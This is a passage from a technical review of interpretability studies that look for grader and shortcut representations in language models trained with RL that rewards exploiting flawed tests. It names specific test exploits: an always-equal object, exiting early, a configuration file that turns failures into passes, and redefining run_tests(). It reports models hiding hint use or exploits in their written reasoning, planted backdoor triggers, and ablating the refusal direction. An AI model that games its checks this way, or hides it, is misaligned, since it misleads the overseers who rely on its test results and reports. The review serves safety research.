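The feature for final answers became active on more tokens, while the one for unit tests became stronger on the same tokens. The feature for being scored is active four times as often as before but still ranks last, and it would be far down the list in a dictionary of thousands. When looking for grader representations, it helps to record the share of tokens on which a feature is active separately from its strength, and to look at relative changes too, although a relative ranking will favour rare features that happen to vary a lot.

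### When a dictionary transfers

In *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) replaced a chat model's activations at a middle layer with a dictionary's reconstructions and measured how well the model still predicted text. For Mistral-7B, a dictionary from the base model did nearly as well as one from the chat model, though it used more features per token. Transfer failed for Gemma v1 2B, whose weights changed unusually much during chat tuning. It also failed on the fewer than 1% of tokens with activations of extremely large norm, such as the marker that begins a text. Fine-tuning the Mistral dictionary on 5 million tokens fixed this second problem, compared with the 800 million used to train a new dictionary.

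A dictionary may fit poorly because of the text rather than the model. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov et al., 2026) separated the two effects in six pairs of base and chat models. Moving from web text to chat text raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and moving from the base model to the chat model on that text added only 2–3%. Anyone applying a dictionary to programming transcripts should therefore measure its error on both checkpoints using those transcripts, because the error may be high even before RL.

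*SAEPO* (2026) reports a test of one dictionary on Qwen3-1.7B-Base before and after RL, using the same mathematics and programming answers both times. After RL, the dictionary's reconstructions had average cosine similarities to the real activations of 0.932 on mathematics and 0.945 on programming. Of the 1,000 features most often active before RL, 94.3% and 96.6% respectively were still in the top 1,000. These results are encouraging, but the training method used the dictionary to decide which tokens to credit, which might favour changes the dictionary can describe. A grader feature could also be too rare to affect a count of the most frequent features.

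Reconstruction scores can be misleading in another way. In some models, activations vary enormously along one direction that carries little of the content. If that direction holds a share *w*₁ of the variance and the dictionary reconstructs it almost perfectly, then, as *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows,

FVU of everything else ≈ FVU reported / (1 − *w*₁)

For Qwen-2.5-7B, the dictionaries explained 99.96% of the total variance. With the dominant direction removed, they left 33% of the remaining content unexplained, about 890 times the unexplained share of the total. Unless researchers remove that direction before computing the error, a dictionary could pass the check while missing much of what matters.

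A dictionary is less likely to transfer between two checkpoints the more training separates them. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) describes dictionaries for a small model's output matrix, the matrix that turns activations into predictions. A dictionary from the end of pretraining failed on early checkpoints. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) instead trains a dictionary at every checkpoint and pairs features that respond similarly to the same samples. This allows features to appear and disappear between checkpoints, but a feature may also lack a match only because of randomness in dictionary training.

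### When training creates a direction the dictionary lacks

If RL creates a new direction, the dictionary assigns part of it to existing features and leaves the rest in the reconstruction error. Suppose the new direction has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to the direction of a unit-test feature, and no other feature fits it. An activation of length 5 along the new direction then adds 3 to the unit-test feature and leaves a perpendicular remainder of length 4 in the error. A researcher looking only at the features concludes that the model represents unit tests more strongly, although 64% of the new activation's squared length is in the error.

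The new direction would barely raise the average error. If activations have an average squared distance of 400 from their mean and the dictionary misses 20% of that, its average squared error is 80. The new direction adds 16 to the error on the tokens where it appears. If those are 1% of all tokens, the FVU rises from 20% to about 20.04%.

A better check is to average the error vector *h* − *ĥ* at the end of programming prompts, separately before and after RL, and subtract one average from the other. In the example, this would recover the missing part, which researchers could then test by steering.

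Galichin and colleagues' study of refusal shows that a carried-over dictionary can miss much of a direction and still be useful. They selected the 64 base-model features that most strongly distinguished harmful from harmless requests in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, and combined them to approximate its refusal direction. The approximation had a cosine similarity of 0.51 to the real direction, so it captured about a quarter of the squared length. The rest could be in the dictionary's other 65,000 features or in its reconstruction error. Yet ablating the approximation reduced the proportion of safe answers to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as much as ablating the real direction did. Adding it on harmless requests made the model refuse about half the time.

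Galichin and colleagues interpret this as "feature drift", in which fine-tuning changes when existing features are active. When they selected 64 features using the base model's activations instead, only five were the same, and ablation worked much less well. So the features involved in refusal mostly existed before chat tuning, but they were active on other inputs.

### Training one dictionary on every checkpoint

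A dictionary trained on activations from all the checkpoints together is more likely to capture new directions. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used this approach with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and its checkpoints from GRPO training on mathematics. Unlike a crosscoder, the dictionary has one encoder and one decoder for all checkpoints, so each feature keeps a single direction.

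About ten features accounted for most of the change. The largest change in mean activation was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, near the output. Features for arithmetic operators, mathematical formatting and the start of a new step became more active, and features for the objects and units in a problem became less active. But Du and colleagues measured these changes at the last token of the prompt and named the features from the tokens the model generated afterwards, so a feature that marks a new step in an answer may represent something else at the end of the prompt.

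Du and colleagues tested what the strengthened features do by adding the features' directions to the original model. The strict score counts an answer only if it is correct and inside a required wrapper, which lets the grader find it.

| Model | Strict accuracy | Answers with the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 9.2% |
| Original with steering | 19.2% | 60.0% |
| After RL | 17.5% | 53.3% |

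Accuracy regardless of format changed much less, so most of the early gain came from presenting answers in a form the grader accepts. After 2,000 more steps, accuracy regardless of format had risen from 30.0% to 40.8%, so later training did improve the mathematics.

This matters for any search for grader representations, because the features that grew most relate to what the grader accepts, even though its verdicts were sound. These features don't necessarily represent a grader. A model could use the wrapper because wrapped answers earned reward, without internally distinguishing a grader's requirement from any other formatting habit. Training with a robust grader would strengthen such features too.

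In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) studied exploits after supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. For each of three models, they fine-tuned one version on examples of reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions. They then trained dictionaries on the two versions' pooled activations and a classifier on the resulting features. On models fine-tuned on mixtures of the two datasets, the classifier agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's judgements of the answers, with F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

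However, the classifier had learned to tell which version produced an activation, and the versions were trained on texts that differed in many ways besides cheating. Wilhelm and colleagues therefore show that the features contain a usable signal, but it might partly reflect style.

### Stage-wise diffing

Another solution is to let the dictionary change a little and measure how far each feature moves. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned a dictionary of about 256,000 features along two paths. Both began with the original model run on ordinary text and ended with the fine-tuned model run on a mixture that included its fine-tuning text. The paths differed in whether the new text or the new model was introduced first.

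| | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | Start | Model-first midpoint |
| Text that includes fine-tuning data | Data-first midpoint | End |

Every version of the dictionary comes from the same original, so researchers can follow a given feature, such as feature 500, through all four stages. The last step of the data-first path changes only the model, and the last step of the model-first path changes only the text. Bricken and colleagues looked for features whose directions rotated a lot in both of these steps, with a cosine similarity below 0.7 between the direction before and after each step. Such a feature seems to depend on the new model and the new text together.

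One test of the method used models with planted triggers, including one that repeats a hateful phrase whenever the prompt contains a deployment tag. Among the 169 features that rotated a lot in both steps, the furthest outlier was active when the model wrote in its reasoning that the tag was absent, and another was active when it wrote that the tag was present. Steering with this second feature made the model repeat the phrase without any tag. Setting the feature to zero did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but setting 10 to 200 similar features to zero did.

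When asked to flag features related to the planted behaviour, Claude flagged 12% of the 169 features and 4% of a random sample. This is less impressive next to the control, in which the team kept the same texts but replaced the model that had the trigger with an ordinary one. There, Claude flagged 17% of the features that rotated most. These mostly responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. The method also found relevant features in a model that inserts security flaws into code and in a larger version of that model. Claude flagged 17% of the selected features in the first and 8% in the larger one.

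Bricken and colleagues describe the work as preliminary and conclude that the method is sensitive but prone to false positives. In their tests, it separated the trigger features from unrelated changes better than an early crosscoder had. For an exploit-rewarding run, the new text would be transcripts containing exploits, and false positives would again be a problem. A feature could rotate just because the dictionary was trained on many classes whose equality method returns "true". Repeating the procedure on the same transcripts with a robust-grader model would show how many features rotate for that reason.

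### Transcoder adapters

All of these dictionaries describe a model's activations, most of which RL leaves as they were. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, instead describe only the change in what each layer computes. If FF is the feed-forward part of a layer and *x* is its input, they train a sparse network *T* so that

FF(base)(*x*) + *T*(*x*) ≈ FF(reasoning model)(*x*)

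Each feature in *T* reads the input and adds a fixed direction to the output, in proportion to its activation. The base model's computation stays in place, so *T* has to supply only what fine-tuning changed.

They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a version fine-tuned on reasoning transcripts from DeepSeek-R1, and gave each of the 28 layers 8,192 adapter features. They trained the adapters to match the reasoning model's activations and predictions with few active features. During training, they also swapped activations between the real and approximate models partway through the network and required the predictions to remain similar, which discourages an adapter from producing the right answer through activations that the real model's later layers could not use.

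The adapters needed an average of 0.1 to 10 active features per layer on each token, while dictionaries that reconstruct whole activations typically need 20 to 200. Hu and colleagues measured how often each model's most probable next token differed from the reasoning model's:

| Model | Different next token |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Reasoning model with the base model's feed-forward parts | 28.5% |
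| The same, with adapters at 0.1 active features per layer | 13.6% |
| The same, with adapters at 10 active features per layer | 9.2% |
| The same, with the feed-forward parts fine-tuned directly | 8.5% |

The densest adapters achieved about 96% of the improvement from direct fine-tuning on the same data, which is a realistic limit. Models with these adapters also produced answers as long as the reasoning model's and typically recovered 50–90% of its accuracy gain. But every version with adapters kept the reasoning model's attention, so the experiment doesn't show that the feed-forward changes would be enough without the attention changes.

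#### What the features did

A language model classified 7,000 of the features by the text that activated them. About 48% looked like features found in any language model, such as those for punctuation, and 37% responded to technical content in mathematics, science or code. Only 8.6% related directly to reasoning behaviours. Hu and colleagues suggest that reasoning training may work more through domain knowledge than through new reasoning mechanisms. That is possible, but the number of features of each kind is weak evidence of their effects, since a few reasoning features could matter more than thousands of punctuation features.

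Their study of the word "Wait", which reasoning models often write before reconsidering an answer, is stronger because it includes interventions. In one example, the model wrote "Wait" just after reaching the correct answer, 70. The team traced the contributions to that word and found two main groups of adapter features, one that promotes hesitation words and another that is active on the prompt's formatting tokens. They found no meaningful contribution from the proposed answer, and no adapter features that checked it or represented uncertainty.

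They then selected 5,623 features of these two kinds, or 2.4% of the total. Removing them lowered the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens and shortened the average answer from 7,800 to 3,500 tokens. Accuracy stayed the same on three of four tests and fell from 26% to 20% on the AIME. Removing 50,000 random features had a smaller effect on hesitation. Adding both groups to the reasoning model with the base feed-forward parts raised the frequency of "wait" to 8.2. The frequency was 0.2 with the formatting features alone and 1.5 with the hesitation features alone.

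Features chosen for promoting "wait" were unsurprisingly necessary for producing it, but the more useful finding is that little else was involved. "Wait" looks like the result of an internal check, yet it came largely from a general tendency to write it in this chat format. An exploit could have an equally simple cause, with some features that activate on a programming prompt and others that promote the exploit's first tokens. Adapters between an exploit-rewarding run and its starting checkpoint might reveal such a mechanism, or show that a feature for tests also contributes.

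However, Hu and colleagues studied a model that learned from transcripts, and they haven't shown that the method works as well after RL. Adapters also don't describe changes to attention, which may matter if a model learns to attend to an earlier description of the tests. An adapter feature represents a new computation, but the information that activates it may be old. If the base model already encodes "a program will score this", the adapter could use that information to push the output towards the exploit. The existing representation would then be more prominent, in that it affects the output more, but no new representation would have formed.

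### Features behind new successes

In their April 2026 study of why RL generalises, Shi and colleagues also looked for the features behind a change in behaviour. Their models had trained on 47,000 mathematics problems, either with RL or on worked solutions, and the team tested them on other subjects. For Qwen3-4B, RL raised accuracy on a common-sense test from 20.1% to 50.5%, while training on worked solutions left it at 19.6%. On science questions, RL raised accuracy from 78.5% to 89.5%, while training on worked solutions lowered it to 51.8%.

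To follow the features over time, Shi and colleagues saved five checkpoints from each run and trained a crosscoder on each checkpoint together with the base model. They then listed the 50 features most specific to each checkpoint. When the model was trained on worked solutions, many features stayed on the list from early in training, but under RL, the lists from consecutive checkpoints had almost nothing in common until near the end. They conclude that RL keeps reorganising the model's features.

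The conclusion about RL may be too strong. Few features were at all specific to the RL models, so small random differences between crosscoders could change which ones ranked in the top 50. The study also does not explain how features were matched across separately trained crosscoders.

Shi and colleagues next selected questions that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right. They compared each feature's activation at the last token of these questions in the two models, and kept the features that were clearly more active in the RL model on all five non-mathematical tests. This left 50 features for Qwen3-4B and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B. Setting these features to zero in the RL model made it fail some of the selected questions, and fixing them at a high value in the base model made it answer some correctly.

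| Test | Qwen3-4B: lost when disabled | Qwen3-4B: gained when amplified | Qwen2.5-7B: lost when disabled | Qwen2.5-7B: gained when amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 46.2% | 36.3% | 21.9% | 12.5% |
| CommonsenseQA | 43.9% | 36.0% | 24.4% | 24.4% |
| HeadQA | 21.2% | 21.2% | 23.8% | 14.3% |
| SciQ | 14.0% | 38.0% | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 33.3% | 33.3% | 20.0% | 40.0% |

On two tests that played no part in the selection, disabling the features lost 12–25% of the successes, and amplifying them gained 23–33%.

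These effects are large, but the choice of questions makes them hard to interpret. The RL model originally got every selected question right and the base model got every one wrong, so any disturbance can only lower the RL model's score or raise the base model's. OpenBookQA has four options, so a base model that chose again at random would get about 25% of these questions right, compared with the reported gains of 36.3% for one model and 12.5% for the other. Disabling and amplifying the same number of random features would show how much of the effect is specific to the chosen features, but Shi and colleagues report no such control.

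They also encoded each model's activations through that model's own part of the crosscoder's encoder, a method Yu and colleagues showed to be unreliable for similar models. This could have affected which features they found. If a feature's encoder weights happen to favour the RL model, the feature will look more active there on every test, so it could be mistaken for one that supports generalisation across subjects.

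The basic design is still good for studying exploits. Researchers could select the prompts on which the starting checkpoint tries to solve the problem but the trained model cheats, find the features that changed on those prompts, and intervene on those features. They should test the interventions on both the selected prompts and the full set.

### A model that exploits hints without mentioning them

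In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar applied dictionaries from the original model to a model that had learned an exploit through RL. They used GRPO to train Gemma 3 1B, a small chat model from Google, to use hints in the prompts of multiple-choice questions. The trained model answers 98% of questions correctly with hints and 38% without them. Its written reasoning never mentions the hint and instead gives a plausible but invented argument.

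Singhal and Kumar looked for what had changed using transcoders that Google had trained on the original model and released in Gemma Scope 2, which the *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* describes. These are cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted outputs of several later layers. Singhal and Kumar ran them unchanged on the trained model. They reasoned that the transcoders imitate the original computation, so wherever the transcoders fail on the new model, GRPO has added something. They therefore used the reconstruction error, which is a problem when researchers want to read features, to measure the change.

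The failures were concentrated in layers 20 to 23 of the model's 26. Two features, one at layer 12 and one at layer 15, were active on every tested prompt in the trained model and on none in the original. Singhal and Kumar also compared prompts with correct hints to prompts with wrong ones and found that the increase in error was almost the same in both, with a correlation of 0.971. They say this proves the model has a concealment mechanism that doesn't depend on the hint's content.

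The paper also reports a limit that undermines this claim. The transcoders cannot distinguish reading the hint from harmless format changes, and the signal specific to the hint is about ten times smaller than the total change from GRPO.

Suppose the increase in error at each point of measurement is *G* + *H*, where *G* is the general change and *H* is specific to the hint. *G* is the same for correct and wrong hints. If the two values of *H* are completely unrelated to each other and to *G*, the correlation between the two conditions is

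*r* = variance of *G* / (variance of *G* + variance of *H*)

If the standard deviation of *H* is a tenth that of *G*, its variance is a hundredth as large and *r* is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. So we would expect a large shared change of format to produce a correlation like 0.971, even if the model processed correct and wrong hints in entirely different ways. The correlation provides almost no evidence about the hint and none about concealment.

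Comparing correct hints with wrong ones also doesn't help answer this question. A model that copies the suggested answer without checking it would behave the same in both cases, whether it concealed the hint or openly cited it. The comparison could at best suggest that the model doesn't evaluate hints.

The two new features have a similar problem. If they are active on every prompt, they can't distinguish prompts where the model uses a hint from prompts where it doesn't. They may well resemble the features that Hu and colleagues found on formatting tokens. Singhal and Kumar reasonably call them only candidates for part of a hiding mechanism. A direct test would be to ablate them and see whether the model begins to mention the hints it uses.

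Even the location in layers 20 to 23 is weak evidence of an exploit. Du and colleagues found the largest changes near the output after RL with a sound grader, and the small arithmetic model showed the same pattern. A transcoder can also fail at a layer whose weights haven't changed, because changes in earlier layers give it inputs unlike those it was trained on. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy model that cross-layer transcoders can reproduce a multi-step computation as a sum of single steps, so the layer they indicate may not be where the model performs the computation.

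A model may also omit a hint without any mechanism for hiding it. In *Do models say what they learn?*, RL taught a 7-billion-parameter model to decide loan applications by attributes such as nationality, and the model rarely mentioned them in its reasoning. RL that scores only the decision does not reward a model for reporting what the decision depends on. Omission can also depend on the token limit. Zaman (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, found that raising the limit greatly increased how often models mentioned hints, to as much as 90% in some settings. The Gemma model's invented arguments are misleading, but it could produce them by continuing to write the usual kind of reasoning while copying the answer.

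Testing for concealment would take at least two more runs from the same starting model. One would reward the model for using hints and saying so, and the other would use the same questions without hints. The difference between the model that uses hints silently and the one that discloses them would relate to concealment, and the difference between the disclosing model and the one trained without hints would relate to hint use. Each comparison would need several seeds, because a 10% variation in the general change between runs would be as large as the entire hint-specific signal.

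## Grader and shortcut directions in runs that reward exploits

Programming tasks with flawed tests are a better place to look for a grader representation than tasks with hinted answers, which a model can copy without representing a grader. Two studies from 2026 looked for one while models were learning to exploit such tests. Beigi and colleagues found that their model could describe its grader's weaknesses well before it exploited them on a large share of problems. Wu and Tang found that a direction for taking shortcuts rose with the exploit rate, while a direction for evaluation awareness rose moderately in one model and stayed largely flat in the other. Although the two teams measured quite different things, the first result suggests that RL makes grader representations more prominent, and the second suggests that exploits don't require this.

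### Asking a model about its grader

Beigi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, an open programming model, with GRPO on about 3,200 competition problems. The proxy grader ran an incomplete set of tests, and a program could exploit it in three ways: by returning an object that counts as equal to anything, by exiting before the testing tool records a failure, or by adding a configuration file that makes the tool report failures as passes. The model saw the problem statements but not the tests or any mention of these exploits.

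The model may well have known the exploits before RL. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, studied the same three exploits and suggest that coding models can learn the relevant facts from documentation. When they asked a smaller version of the same model about the three techniques, it identified them as exploits both before and after RL.

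Beigi and colleagues describe an ability they call PRIME (proxy reward internalization and mechanistic exploitation), which has three components. Correctness self-assessment is judging whether a program solves the task, proxy recognition is predicting whether a limited grader would accept it, and exploit reasoning is identifying how it could pass without solving the task. A model could also use this ability honestly, to check that a program both solves the problem and passes the tests.

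To measure the components, the team uses its fixed set of candidate programs to ask every checkpoint one question about each component. Two other language models score each answer from 0 to 5. In an audit that treated scores of 4 and 5 as high and the rest as low, the two judges agreed on 94% of cases, and human annotators agreed with them on 92%.

The judges use a rubric that rewards clear, specific answers, but they aren't asked to check whether the answers are right. A confident argument that an exploit is a correct solution would therefore score highly for self-assessment. Still, separate evidence suggests that the model's assessments became more accurate. The share of its reasoning about a fixed set of exploits that treated the program as correct fell from 82% at step 40 to 14% at step 200, and the share that acknowledged the program was wrong rose from 11% to 74%.

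For the activation measurement, Beigi and colleagues label the activation at the end of each question with the score of the answer that follows. From the checkpoint at step 200 they compute one direction per component at each layer:

*v* = (mean activation where the answer scores 4 or 5) − (mean activation where it scores 0 or 1)

They then keep *v* fixed. For an activation *h* from any checkpoint, the projection score is

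*s* = *v*·*h* / ‖*v*‖

and they average it over the whole set of problems and programs. If *v* = (3, 4), an activation of (2, 1) scores 10/5 = 2 and an activation of (5, 5) scores 35/5 = 7.

All the questions about proxy recognition mention a limited evaluator, so the effect of that mention should mostly cancel when one group is subtracted from the other. The remaining difference is between cases where the model gives specifics about the grader and cases where it doesn't.

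### The order in which the components appeared

Beigi and colleagues count a component as present once its score passes 0.25, and exploits as sustained once they make up at least 25% of the model's answers at two consecutive evaluations. Exploits became sustained near step 164. All three components appeared before then, in the order the team had predicted.

| Component | Step, from answers | Step, from activations | Layer | Decoding AUROC | AUROC on unseen exploit types |
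|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | 27 | 22 | 22 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Proxy recognition | 47 | 43 | 28 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Exploit reasoning | 103 | 96 | 34 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

The AUROC measures how well the activations predict whether the coming answer will score 4 or 5. It falls only slightly on exploit types left out of the training data, so the directions aren't specific to one type of exploit. The activation signal appears four to seven steps before the corresponding answers do. That lead is too small to mean much, because the two kinds of score have different scales and a slightly different threshold would change the step at which either one is detected.

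The much longer lead over sustained exploits is more interesting, but it doesn't show that the components came before the first exploits. In the sorting example, the model already wrote the class with the false equality method at step 40, before proxy recognition passed its threshold and about 60 steps before exploit reasoning did. GRPO may have rewarded the trick many times before the model could reliably explain it, so the explanations could just as easily be a result of early exploits as a preparation for later ones. Also, a model might well pass the recognition test first because recognising a trick in a finished program is easier than inventing it.

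The fixed directions could also affect the dates, because a component would look absent if the model first represented it along another direction. According to *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), Nabi found that GRPO can rotate the direction of a retrained probe without changing its accuracy. Computing new directions at each checkpoint would show whether this happened here.

The average projection can also rise without exploits and honest programs becoming easier to tell apart. Suppose half of the programs are exploits, and at an early checkpoint the exploits have a projection of 3 and the honest programs a projection of 1. If these later become 6 and 4, the average has risen from 2 to 5, but the difference between the two groups is still 2. RL may have moved all the activations in that direction, for instance because the model now answers every question about programs in more detail. The accuracy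 with which the directions separate the two groups at each checkpoint would therefore be better evidence than the average projection.

Beigi and colleagues report no curves from a robust-grader run that started from the same checkpoint. This is the study's largest gap, because ordinary RL might account for some of the rise. They do mention an "honest baseline" of about 0.15 for a combined score, the share of the fixed exploits on which all three answers score at least 4. The exploit-rewarding run ended at 0.78, so ordinary RL probably doesn't explain most of the rise. But it might explain the early rise in self-assessment, which has the least to do with exploits.

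#### Predicting exploits from the answers

The combined score passed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before exploits became sustained. Among checkpoints with an exploit rate below 5%, the average exploit rate 20 steps later was 37% for those with a high combined score and 5% for those with a low one.

The score may not be a useful warning of exploits, because high-scoring checkpoints are mostly later ones and exploits increase late in the run anyway. The comparison controls for the current exploit rate but apparently not for the training step, which might predict the coming increase nearly as well. A fair test would compare runs whose exploits begin at very different steps and check whether the score predicts when they begin in each run. The same problem affects the team's finding that the combined score explained 77% of the variation in how often checkpoints gave misaligned answers to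 questions unrelated to programming. The score rose about 45 steps before the rate of those answers did, but both increase over the run.

The direct questions did reveal more than the model's ordinary reasoning. About 33% of the exploit mechanisms that the model could explain when asked were missing from the reasoning it wrote while solving problems. Similarly, Hu and colleagues' study of the three exploits found that in about 30% of confirmed exploits by the two Qwen models, the written reasoning hid the exploit or presented it as legitimate. For Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, the figure was nearly 100%. Finding few mentions of the grader in written reasoning is therefore poor evidence that a model has no grader representation.

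Model size made a large difference. A model with 1.5 billion parameters reached a combined score of only 0.10 and exploited on 8% of problems, compared with 0.62 and 48% for one with 7 billion. But a model can be very good at describing exploits without using them as often as it could. Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest combined score in this comparison, 0.82, yet it also exploited on only 48% of problems.

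### Changing the reward partway through

Beigi and colleagues also copied the model at step 180, when about 40% of its answers were exploits, and continued training the copies with different rewards. In three copies, they fixed two of the grader's weaknesses and left the third. Within 60 steps, the exploit rate was 49% to 61%, and 85% to 91% of the exploits used the remaining weakness. The model's ability to explain that exploit rose 12 to 17 steps before its use of the exploit did.

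This is good evidence that the model had learned more than a single fixed string of code, but weaker evidence that it tracks what its grader checks. If the copy at step 180 already produced all three exploits, GRPO would make the two that now fail less likely and the one that still works more likely, even if the model did not represent why the two had stopped working. The earlier rise in explanations is harder to explain this way, though it would be more convincing if it appeared across several seeds.

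Another copy received the gold grader's score as its reward. Exploits fell from 40% to 6% of answers within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the combined score stayed near 0.73, and the copy could still describe the exploits as well as before. When the researchers restored the flawed grader after 80 steps, exploits reached the 25% threshold again in 22 steps, whereas they had taken 164 steps the first time.

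Beigi and colleagues suggest that the preserved ability explains the quick return. A simpler explanation may be enough, because GRPO can learn an exploit only from a group of answers that contains it. If a fraction *p* of answers are exploits, the chance that a group of 16 contains at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁶

If a model exploits the grader in 3% of its answers, about 39% of groups of 16 answers contain at least one exploit. At a rate of one answer in 1,000, only 1.6% do. A model whose exploit rate has fallen to 3% therefore has about 24 times as many groups to relearn from, regardless of what it represents about the grader. To test whether that representation also speeds relearning, researchers could continue training with the gold grader until the exploit rate is as low as it was at the start, then restore the flawed grader and see whether exploits still return faster than they first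 appeared.

By contrast, the combined score of the copy with random rewards fell from 0.74 towards 0.15 within 70 steps. The team interprets this as evidence that only a consistent reward preserves the ability. However, random rewards don't push the model in any particular direction on average, so such a large fall may mean that noisy updates damaged its general ability to answer questions. Measuring its ordinary programming skill at the same steps would show whether they did.

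### What removing the directions did

Ablation provides the strongest evidence that the representations matter for behaviour. Removing the three directions together while the model wrote programs lowered the exploit rate by 26 percentage points, more than removing random directions, directions made from shuffled labels, or a direction for coding success. Adding the three directions raised the exploit rate. The directions came from questions about finished programs, yet they affected how the model wrote new ones, so the model seems to use whatever they encode in both situations.

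The model's programming ability hardly changed after the ablation. On tasks without a grader, accuracy went from 0.61 to 0.59, while ablating the direction for coding success lowered it to 0.44. But the first ablation also made programs that pass the proxy grader and only part of the gold grader less common, and ordinary failures more common. It therefore made the model generally worse at passing the proxy tests and didn't restore honest solutions. Beigi and colleagues reasonably conclude that the directions are involved in behaviour that depends on the evaluator, and they don't recommend the ablation as a fix.

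The size of the effect is also consistent with other causes. If the exploit rate before the ablation was near its final level of 65%, about 60% of the exploits remained afterward. Those exploits may depend on information stored elsewhere or on habit.

### Models that rewrite their own tests

Wu and Tang studied two smaller models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, using an environment adapted from *Steering RL Training* (2025). The model gets a programming problem and is told that a function called run_tests() will evaluate its solution. It isn't told that the solution can define its own run_tests(). If the solution does this, its version replaces the real one, and the solution passes unless that version raises an error. A correctly formatted answer earns a reward of 0.5, and a pass earns another 3.

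The original experiments used Qwen3-4B, which attempted the exploit in 0.09% of its answers before training. In every run without a countermeasure, the model learned the exploit within about 80 to 100 steps. In the final evaluation, 79% of answers were exploits, and in another 14% the program was correct but the model replaced the tests anyway. The evaluation varied the function's name, so the models had learned more than the name "run_tests". The 14% suggests a strong habit, since replacing the tests brings no benefit when the program already passes, though a model may not know that its program is correct.

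In Wu and Tang's runs, the exploit appeared, receded and came back, a pattern they call a rebound. At step 5, Phi-4-mini wrote a program to check whether two strings differ by one edit, and wrote tests for it. The program failed one of the tests, and the model earned only the 0.5 reward for format. At step 100, on a different problem, the model wrote a test function that prints "All tests pass" without checking anything, and earned the full reward of 3.5.

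GRPO explains most of this sequence. A replacement test that fails earns less than an honest solution that passes, so training first discourages replacing the tests. But these models solve few of the problems honestly, and once an answer contains a test function that can't fail, it earns far more than the other answers in its group. Wu and Tang supported this account by capping the reward for correct solutions, and conclude that models return to exploits because reward from honest solutions is scarce.

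The early attempts may not have been exploits in any strong sense. A programmer told that run_tests() will evaluate the solution might write that function with sensible checks to be thorough, which is roughly what Phi-4-mini did. So a representation of the tests could be active in the first phase without any intention to cheat, and the main change between the phases could be in what the model writes inside the function.

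### Directions from general sentences

Wu and Tang measured how far the models' activations extend during training along directions for three concepts: shortcuts, deception and evaluation awareness. They derived each direction from the models' activations on 80 pairs of sentences they wrote for that concept. The sentences in a pair have similar length and structure but differ in the concept. In one shortcut pair, a metric rewards closing support tickets. The first speaker plans to close them without fixing anything, while the second plans to fix the underlying problem.

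The cosine similarities of at least 0.99 with the starting model's directions need not conflict with Nabi's result, because RL on programming problems is unlikely to change how a model reads sentences about surveys and support tickets. A retrained probe is also less stable than a direction from matched sentences, since many different probes can separate the same two groups equally well. The high similarities show that these three directions stayed usable, but they are little evidence about whether a representation of programming tests rotated.

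The shortcut direction followed the exploit rate most closely in both models. Scores on the deception direction rose modestly, but the scores of exploits and other answers overlapped a lot. Evaluation awareness rose moderately in Phi-4-mini and stayed largely flat in Llama-3.2-3B, even though Llama also learned to exploit on 79% of problems. The weak result for deception fits earlier work described in *Honesty Is a Race*. In that work, a probe for exploits in the model's own kind of task still worked after RL, while general deception probes did much worse.

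The results don't clearly show that exploits have more to do with taking shortcuts than with representing a grader, because several of the shortcut sentence pairs are explicitly about graders. In one pair, an evaluator looks for refusal keywords, and the speaker decides either to include the keywords regardless of content or to write something safe. Both sentences mention the evaluator, so the mention itself should mostly cancel out. The direction captures something closer to "score well without doing the task", which still requires some notion of a score.

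In each evaluation-awareness pair, one sentence has a speaker who believes that somebody is testing their abilities, ethics or alignment and decides to perform for that observer, while the other treats the problem as worth solving for its own sake. This kind of testing is rather different from a unit test. A model could strongly represent "a function called run_tests() will execute this code" without representing that anybody is watching. Llama's flat score is therefore decent evidence that exploits don't require a growing sense of being observed, but very weak evidence that its representation of the tests didn't grow.

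The prompts may also complicate the comparison. In *Steering RL Training*, the prompts for the robust-grader runs leave out the sentence that names the evaluation function. If Wu and Tang kept this difference, the prompts in their two kinds of run would contain different amounts of information about evaluation before training began. In that case, researchers should measure changes from each run's own starting point, or give both trained models the same prompts.

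### Using the shortcut score in training

Wu and Tang used the shortcut score to reduce the rewards of suspicious answers before GRPO computes the advantages. Their best version multiplied the reward by a factor that shrinks as the score rises. It lowered Phi-4-mini's exploit rate from 99.9% to 24.9% and Llama's from 78.9% to 15.1%. Phi-4-mini also solved 12.0% of problems honestly, compared with 1.2% without this change. Subtracting a penalty from the reward and suppressing the direction while the model wrote its answers both worked less well, leaving exploit rates between 48% and 72%.

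The discount's success shows that the score identifies exploits well enough to discourage them. An accurate text classifier could do the same, so this success doesn't show that the direction causes exploits. Suppressing the direction is closer to a causal test, and its weaker result suggests that the models can learn to exploit without it. Wu and Tang explain that training can still change the weights in ways that bypass the suppressed direction.

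#### Which token the score comes from

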